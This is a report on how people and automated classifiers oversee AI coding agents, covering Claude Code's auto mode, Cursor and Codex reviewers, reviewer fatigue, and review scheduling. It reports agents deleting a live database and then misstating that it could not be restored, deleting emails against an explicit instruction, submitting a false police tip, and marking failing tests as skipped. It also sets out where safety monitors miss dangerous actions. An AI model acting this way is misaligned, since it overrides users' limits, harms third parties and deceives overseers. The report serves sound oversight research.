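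Auto mode therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions, because something the sub-agent read may have misdirected it. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still gets the results, with a warning at the top. The sub-agent has already acted by then, so this final check can only limit what the main agent does next.

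### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. The second contained 52 dangerous actions from real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

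| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real dangerous actions | Misses, generated data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

As with the invoice screener, the slower second reviewer never sees the actions the first one passes, so it can't catch what the first one missed, and it could miss more by clearing harmful actions the first one flagged.

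Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would stop about 9 of them, along with 849 harmless ones. With the slower check, auto mode would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The second step removes roughly 800 false alarms but misses one more dangerous action, which is sensible only if that miss does less damage than the 800 false alarms. That may well be true for everyday coding, especially since a false alarm usually means the agent retries once, but it is unlikely to be true if the missed action deletes a company's customer database.

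The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

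People who give vague instructions should expect much less protection from auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk of a task unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never reviews edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did review, and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues regard these requests as a different workload from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict the 17% figure.

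A check that reads only the command is also limited because the same command can do different things in different projects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewing model what had changed before any change became permanent. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with this method inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used another company's models as agent and reviewer, so neither figure is the harm rate of Claude Code as Anthropic ships it.

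Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since March. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial cases, Anthropic made changes, and Apollo tested it again, partly on cases Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%, the rate used for the weak reviewer in the invoice example), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

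Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 commands that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from those numbers.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the classifier together caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and catching those six would have required every tester to keep answering every prompt. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

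People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could be because people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth.

The study's limits affect how far the 13.6% applies. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results are weak evidence of how much individuals differ. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in many of the 52 real cases the danger depended on what the user had meant. Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to present well.

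The developer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that tired people approve too much, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an agent in the material it reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models already succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the test can't show how much auto mode's classifier adds.

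Data from ordinary use agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual for sensitive work, so the difference may be because manual sessions more often involved production systems, the ones customers depend on.

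### People who did better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a very different result with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance.

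Based on Yan's counts, people who approved every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, the automatic reviewer roughly 54%, and the group with rules roughly 40%. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. People who approved every action therefore did at least about as well as the automatic reviewer, and far better than Anthropic's testers.

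Several differences could explain this. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone out, and the actions were easy to understand. More than a third of the actions were also wrong, which gave participants a reason to keep checking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A person can be a useful approver under those conditions, but a working day with a coding agent is unlike them.

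The rules failed because they still left participants to make most decisions one at a time. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but an "ask" rule protects users only if they reject overreaching actions when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt.

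### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who read every request carefully.

The invoice calculation shows how much the value of a review depends on the possible damage. Suppose one in 10,000 commands is dangerous and gets past the classifier, and a person catches only 5% of those. If the damage would be €1,000,000, reading a command prevents an average loss of €5. Half a minute of a reviewer's time at €45 an hour costs about €0.38, so the review is worthwhile even with a poor reviewer. If the damage would be €1,000, the review prevents an average loss of only half a cent and isn't worthwhile. Users in auto mode can apply this by writing a rule that requires a prompt for particular actions, such as sending code to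 the shared server.

### Cursor and Codex

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar system called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that commands on an approved list or confined to a sandbox (an isolated area with limited access) mostly skip the check. A small model reviews the rest and sends the agent an explanation when it blocks a command.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Cursor's can open project files before it decides, so it can read a script the agent is trying to run. This helps with commands whose text reveals little, but it also exposes the classifier to whatever those files contain.

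Cursor's developers tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from their own work and on generated cases of rare dangers. They also ran the same cases repeatedly and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks for one action, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. In use, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Both figures measure convenience, and a reviewer that allowed everything would score better on both. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often Cursor's reviewer allows actions it should block.

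OpenAI's version for Codex relies more on the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside it and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. The coding agent found another way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so the user got 3 prompts instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of generated cases in which the agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer can still be misled and doesn't guarantee security.

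### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people tire, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automatic guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C* and then gets steadily worse. At the ℓth review, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

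*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a catch rate of 100% for the first 25 cases, falling to 80% at the 35th and to its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

The best threshold is high enough that the reviewer isn't sent too many actions, but low enough that the guard doesn't approve dangerous ones by itself.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
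| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An unnecessary request can make a reviewer less likely to catch dangerous actions later. Suppose the reviewer is at the 35th case and ten dangerous actions are due before the 65th. An extra request now moves each of them back one place and lowers the chance of catching it by 0.02, so the reviewer can expect to catch 0.2 fewer in total. The reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at this point, so the extra request has to be at least 25% likely to be dangerous to make up for the loss. For the same reason, a flood of harmless requests, whether accidental or deliberate, can make the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one that comes later.

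Turan says these results follow from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. The high numbers in the table also reflect a weak guard and a deliberately difficult set of actions. Which actions count as dangerous is also debatable, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on the labels. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the most cautious called 45 safe.

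Like Turan's reviewer, Anthropic's testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. But Turan's reviewer starts at 100%, while the testers stopped only about 17% even early in a session. Fatigue therefore can't account for most of what they missed, and fewer prompts alone wouldn't have made them good reviewers. The remaining prompts also have to give people enough information to judge the action and a reason to expect that some actions are bad.

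### Capping the load and planting errors

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes limiting agents' work to what reviewers can handle. An organisation would set a maximum number of reviews per person for each risk level and time period. If the work exceeded that maximum, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, whereas usually the agents keep going and reviewers respond to requests faster.

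Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long they look at each one and how often they overrule the agent, so that the problem is noticed in time. A sudden drop in reading time is a useful warning, but none of these numbers measures whether the reviewer would catch a mistake. To test that, they recommend planting known errors among the real requests and comparing how many reviewers find under a normal workload with how many they find when they have enough time. If reviewers miss the errors only under the normal workload, the workload is the likely cause. If they miss them even with enough time, they need better information or training.

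Anthropic's study was a large test of reviewers using planted errors. A company can copy its main precaution by changing only what the reviewer sees, so that approving a planted request does nothing. The errors should resemble mistakes agents actually make, since an absurd command tests only whether reviewers are paying any attention. A company also needs a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from one who catches 13.6%, but not to detect a modest decline from one month to the next.

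## Long coding sessions: watching an agent and interrupting it

A developer who has turned off Claude Code's permission prompts can still supervise a long session by watching the commands and edits as they appear and pressing a key to stop the agent. This protects the developer only if they interrupt at the right moments, and whether they do is much harder to measure than an approval rate.

### What the usage logs show

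The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with software that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The unit in the Claude Code figures is the turn, which starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a developer who looks away for a minute will usually miss the whole turn and can only check the result. Watching matters more in long turns, and the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

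Anthropic also compared newer and more experienced users among people who had signed up since September 2025.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users oversee the agent differently, but not necessarily less effectively.

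That is plausible, but other things could produce the same numbers. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, whereas a user without prompts has to interrupt, so some of the rise in interruptions may be the same objections in another form. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months was running about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked this way from the start.

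Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping an agent because it is slow does little for safety, so the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% doesn't necessarily mean that users caught more mistakes.

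The interruption rate also doesn't show whether anyone intervened in time. Suppose a user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and 20 of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake. The rate is 9% whether the user stopped 18 of those 20 mistakes before they did any damage or only 2. To find out which happened, someone would have to examine the turns that nobody interrupted, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions directly.

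Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this fall as a good sign, and it takes the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, we can't tell from the number of interruptions alone whether someone is supervising well or not supervising at all.

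All these data predate auto mode, so developers who avoided the prompts usually had no automatic check on each action either.

### When the agent stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This suggests that it can tell, to some extent, when a task is too hard for it.

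In 35% of the stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 21% it asked for test results or other diagnostic information, so most of the stops had little to do with danger. Only 11% were requests for approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may explain some of the pattern.

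If an agent asks questions, the person doesn't have to be watching when a problem comes up. But this helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and coding agents are often badly overconfident. *Babysitting AI Agents* searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work and found 6,623 separate complaints. Of these, 276 were about an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 were about an agent that asked when it should have carried on. People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a needless question, so these counts don't measure how often each happens. They do show that agents still fail to ask in cases where users badly wanted them to.

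### What developers say they do

Logs record interruptions but not what the developer does the rest of the time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers about this in hour-long interviews in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Across the interviews, the developers described four kinds of oversight.

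| Stage | What developers do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the task | Set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete | They know too little about how the agent works to choose the right limits |
| Joint planning | Revise a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | It is hard to tell how much detail the agent needs |
| During the run | Glance at the log | Redirecting an agent in the middle of a task often fails |
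| Afterwards | Read the changes and run tests | They didn't write the code, and each fix may mean reading it all again |

The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never looked through its reasoning. Indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, were usually what caught their attention. One developer who had tried to redirect agents found that they didn't get back on track, so the only remedy was to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again.

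This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users interrupt more because they monitor more actively. They may instead come back, find the agent has been working for too long, and stop it. However, the interviews predate the period Anthropic studied. The developers interviewed also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why they saw little need to watch.

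For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed developers at work instead of relying on their recollections. Nineteen developers with at least three years' experience spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The developers insisted on distinguishing monitoring from waiting. While waiting, one planned the next job for an agent, and another did other work or watched YouTube. A third alternated between reading the agent's output and stepping away, and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong on their return.

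Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. In the 30 they coded first, 366 passages were about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. They had chosen threads that discussed supervision at length, so these counts don't measure how developers spend their time, but the counts are consistent with the interviews.

Many of the developers on Reddit put their effort into the plan, hoping to have less to watch and correct later. They listed the files the agent could change and the things it must not do. Some had the agent question them until everything was clear, and others had a second agent criticise the plan. One reported that agents could then run for days without interruption. Planning is a good place for human attention, because changing a paragraph of the plan takes a minute and can prevent days of changes to the finished program.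 But the developer still has to check whether the agent followed the plan.

Developers often don't check whether an agent followed its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers tended to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Among the Reddit complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*, 11.5% were about agents that departed from what was agreed or expected. In one case, the agent quietly did something else after the user had approved its plan. Developers also relied on tests to show that code was correct. That is usually sensible, but when another user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, it marked them to be skipped.

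How well the reviewer knows the subject also matters. One developer in the interviews had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked fine. A review like this can take as long as an expert's but catch far fewer mistakes.

Intervening more often doesn't necessarily help. Developers on Reddit described long sessions in which, with each correction, an agent built on its earlier assumptions and drifted further from the original request. After several failed corrections, going back to the last good version may be quicker than asking for another fix.

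### What there is to watch

Choosing what to look at is part of the difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues describe several axes of monitoring, three of which matter most here. Suppose a developer has an agent move a company's customer records to a new database overnight.

The developer can monitor the result or the process. Monitoring the result means counting the records in the morning, which takes little effort but comes too late if the agent deleted the originals at midnight. Monitoring the process means following the agent's steps as they happen. Tomašev and colleagues consider this essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the outcome. Someone has to stay awake to do this, unless software raises an alarm at an event such as the first deletion.

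Monitoring can also be direct or indirect. Direct monitoring asks the agent for its status or has it send updates. Indirect monitoring infers progress from the agent's effects, here by looking at the two databases. Tomašev and colleagues point out that indirect monitoring can be less precise and fails when the effects are hard to see. Its large advantage for a coding agent is that it doesn't rely on the agent's reports, which can be false. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 10.3% of the complaints were about agents misreporting their own actions. Reading the agent's written reasoning doesn't solve this problem, since that reasoning may not match what drives the agent's behaviour.

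The third choice is how far down the chain to look. If the main agent gives the copying to a sub-agent, the developer may see only the main agent's summary. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the agent it delegated to and pass a signed report upwards. The developer then has to trust the main agent's ability to check the sub-agent's work, so they also propose that an outside body certify how agents do this checking. A signature can prove who wrote a report and that nobody altered it, but the developer still has to count the records to confirm that the sub-agent copied them all.

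### Four conditions for an interruption to work

Interrupting an agent prevents harm only if the person notices the problem in time to react and the stop command works. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether someone can undo the damage.

Suppose a person notices 60% of an agent's serious mistakes as they happen, reacts in time to half of those, and has a stop command that works 95% of the time. They stop 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 29%, of the mistakes before they do harm. If someone can undo 80% of the rest, about 14% of all serious mistakes do lasting damage. Raising the share noticed to 90% would cut this to 11%, while raising the share that can be undone to 95% would cut it to 4%. In this example, better backups reduce lasting damage more than a more alert supervisor does, but they would help far less with an agent that mostly sends emails.

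Most actions can probably be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the almost one million actions it sampled from other companies' software were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

The most serious agent failures may also be the hardest to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read descriptions of five out of 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). They gave the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5, to an agent bypassing a security control. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and people may rate a failure as serious partly because they think they would miss it.

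Three incidents show how the conditions can fail in practice.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted the live database even though he had declared a freeze on changes. He found out afterwards, so he had no chance to interrupt. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data, and he could easily have believed it and given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was separating development databases from live ones. That is a better remedy than closer watching, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

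In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. In a post that appears in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, Yue said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

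Yue noticed in time to save part of her inbox, but the stop command failed. A message asking an agent to stop works only if the software delivers it mid-task and the model obeys it. Shutting down the program doesn't depend on the model, so a remote supervisor needs a way to do that.

The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue suspects that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to save space. If the condensed version left out her instruction to wait, the agent no longer had it, just as Claude Code can lose a limit set in conversation. Testing on a small inbox couldn't have revealed this problem, which would arise only in a large one.

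**The false police tip.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic was lucky that the site had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm.

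Nobody at Anthropic noticed in time, so a faster stop command would have made no difference. A tip is also hard to take back once an investigator has acted on it. Like Replit, Anthropic responded by removing the agent's ability to cause the problem, in this case by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

| | Replit | Email agent | Police tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | Afterwards | During the deletions | About two months later |
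| Time to act | None | Enough to save some emails | None |
| Stop command | No chance to use one | Failed by phone, worked at the computer | No chance to use one |
| Reversible | Yes, despite the agent's report | Depends on whether the mail service keeps deleted messages | Not fully, though the site filtered it out |

These incidents became known because something went wrong, and successful interventions rarely make the news, so the incidents can't show how often watching succeeds. They do show that each condition can fail on its own, so a company has to test each one. The stop command is the easiest to test. Someone can start a harmless long task, try to halt it from a phone and see how many more steps the agent takes.

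The response to a problem should also depend on whether the task's effects can be undone. If they can, Tomašev and colleagues would let software automatically reassign a failed task. If the task is critical and irreversible, they would halt the work or call a person.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the supervisor's ability, which this report has so far treated as fixed. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when they have to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

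A supervisor has to know how to do the task, understand the current state of the work and think critically about what the agent proposes. Delegating to an agent can weaken all three abilities. People who delegate most of their programming practise it less, those who watch passively understand the code less well than those who write it, and after a long run of harmless requests, people stop examining each one. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make users even less careful.

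The interviews with developers support the claim about weaker understanding. Several developers found agent-written code hard to troubleshoot, and one spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is weaker. Much of it is self-reported or comes from other kinds of work, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That result doesn't show whether a programmer will overlook a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues raise the feedback loop as a possibility but don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

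Anthropic is more optimistic about experienced users. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The second claim is well supported, since Anthropic's testers stopped few of the planted commands when asked to approve them. But this doesn't show that people who watch the agent do better, because the usage study counted how often they interrupted and didn't measure the mistakes they missed. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same habits may work less well in law or medicine, where checking the work can require as much expertise as doing it.

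The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Neither wants people to approve every step. Mitchell and colleagues would have the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, and would reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. But they dispute the assumption that a person who is free to intervene will remain able to do so.

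One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' position is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people aren't adapting.

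Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and do nothing for someone too tired to read them. They also dispute the suggestion that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has demonstrated such models and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. That reply is convincing for now, since even an agent with good intentions can misunderstand a request or lose an instruction.

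Some evidence fits both views. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than did people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned to spot and repair the problem, as Anthropic would expect, or they may have grown used to it.

Existing data can't settle the question because the decline Bainbridge described may take years, and Anthropic's experienced users had been using Claude Code for a few months at most. Their exposure is still large, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with it. A direct test would follow the same developers for a year or more, occasionally plant realistic mistakes in their agents' work, and record how many they catch before the mistakes would cause damage. Half of the developers, chosen at random,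 would do some of their programming without an agent. If only the other half got worse at catching mistakes, regular practice without an agent would be worth the time it takes.

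## Literature reviews and web pages: where to place a few reviews

Suppose an agent spends hours writing a ten-part report, and its user can't watch throughout but has time to read the draft three times. An early reading lets the user correct the agent's idea of the task, but a late one covers more of the work. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat the choice of when to read as a scheduling problem. Their main result, the nonuniformity principle, is that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on.

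### What the schedule has to balance

In their model, an agent works through *T* stages and produces one piece of the work at each, such as a paragraph. A person reviews the draft after *K* of these stages, numbered *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>K</sub>. The person knows what each piece should be like, while the agent has only its initial instructions and the feedback so far. Luo and Ding represent the ideal piece at stage *t* by a number *Z*<sub>t</sub> and the piece in the finished work by *w*<sub>t</sub>. The best schedule minimises

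Σ<sub>t</sub> E[(*w*<sub>t</sub> − *Z*<sub>t</sub>)²] + Σ<sub>k</sub> *c*(*s*<sub>k</sub>).

The first sum is the expected error in the finished work, and the second is the cost of the reviews.

A piece that the agent writes *r* stages after a review has an expected error of ρ(*r*), which grows as the agent works alone for longer. The next review multiplies this error by κ, the revision factor, so a κ of 0.5 means that a review removes half the error. Pieces written after the final review keep all their error. Later reviews also take more effort, because the person reads the whole draft each time and the draft keeps growing.

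In the simplest version, each stage without a review adds the same amount of error, σ², and each stage of the draft takes effort λ to read. If the person reviews after a gap of four stages, the pieces in that gap have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 times σ² before the review, or 10σ² in total. With κ = 0.5, 5σ² remains after the review. The best schedule depends on κ and on the ratio η = λ/σ², which compares the effort of reading one more stage with the error that stage adds.

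### Three results about spacing

If reading takes no effort, the person should space the reviews almost evenly. A gap of five stages and a gap of one together contain 15 + 1 = 16 units of error before revision, while two gaps of three contain 6 + 6 = 12. In the best schedule, therefore, the gaps that end in a review differ in length by at most one stage.

If a longer draft takes more effort to read, then in the best schedule, each gap before a review is at least as long as the previous gap. Suppose a gap of four stages came before a gap of two. Swapping them would leave the error unchanged, because the schedule would still have one gap of each length. But the review between them would come two stages earlier, when there is less to read, so the original schedule can't have been the best. This argument doesn't cover the stretch after the last review, which can be any length.

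If the reading cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews belong at the start. With ten stages, three reviews and a κ of 0.5, this happens once the cost ratio exceeds 6. The person then reads the first three pieces as they appear and doesn't see the other seven.

In Luo and Ding's model, the best schedule places reviews early only because the person rereads everything each time. Luo and Ding partly attribute the early reviews to feedback narrowing down what the agent might do, which is plausible, but their proof doesn't use this. A review after stage 1 of the model helps with the next piece exactly as much as a review after stage 8 does. If the person read only the pieces added since the last review, the total reading would depend only on where the last review came, and even spacing would be best again. Software that highlights new text could therefore change the best schedule, though someone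 who reads only the new text may miss a contradiction with an earlier paragraph.

### The algorithm by hand

The algorithm finds the best schedule for the simple version by starting with the shortest possible gaps, which puts the reviews after stages 1, 2 and 3. It then adds the remaining *T* − *K* stages one at a time, putting each in the gap where it increases the total least.

Call the gaps *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub> and so on, with *d*<sub>K</sub> for the stretch after the last review. In units of σ², adding a stage to a gap that ends in a review costs

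κ(*d*<sub>j</sub> + 1) + η(*K* − *j*).

The first term is the error in the added piece after revision. The second is the extra reading, since a longer gap delays the review at its end and every review after that. Adding a stage after the last review increases the total by *d*<sub>K</sub> + 1, because nobody reads or corrects that piece. Each further stage in the same gap increases the total by more than the one before, so always choosing the smallest increase leads to the best schedule overall.

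With ten stages, three reviews, a κ of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 0.6, there are seven stages to add.

| Step | Cost in first gap | Cost in second gap | Cost in third gap | Cost after last review | Gaps after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | **1.0** | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | **1.6** | 2.0 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | **2.0** | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | **2.1** | 3.0 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
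| 5 | 2.8 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 3, 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | **2.6** | 3.0 | 1, 2, 4, 2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | **2.7** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |

The reviews therefore come after stages 1, 4 and 8, and the last two stages get no review. With a cost ratio of 0.1, the same procedure places a review after every third stage, at stages 3, 6 and 9.

Few people know their own revision factor or cost ratio, but misjudging them moderately does little harm. At a cost ratio of 0.6, the total of error and reading cost is 19.3 for the best schedule and 20.8, or 8% more, for reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9. Bunching the reviews raises the total much more, to 30.4 for reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 and 33.1 for reviews after stages 1, 2 and 3.

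### Forty literature reviews and ten web pages

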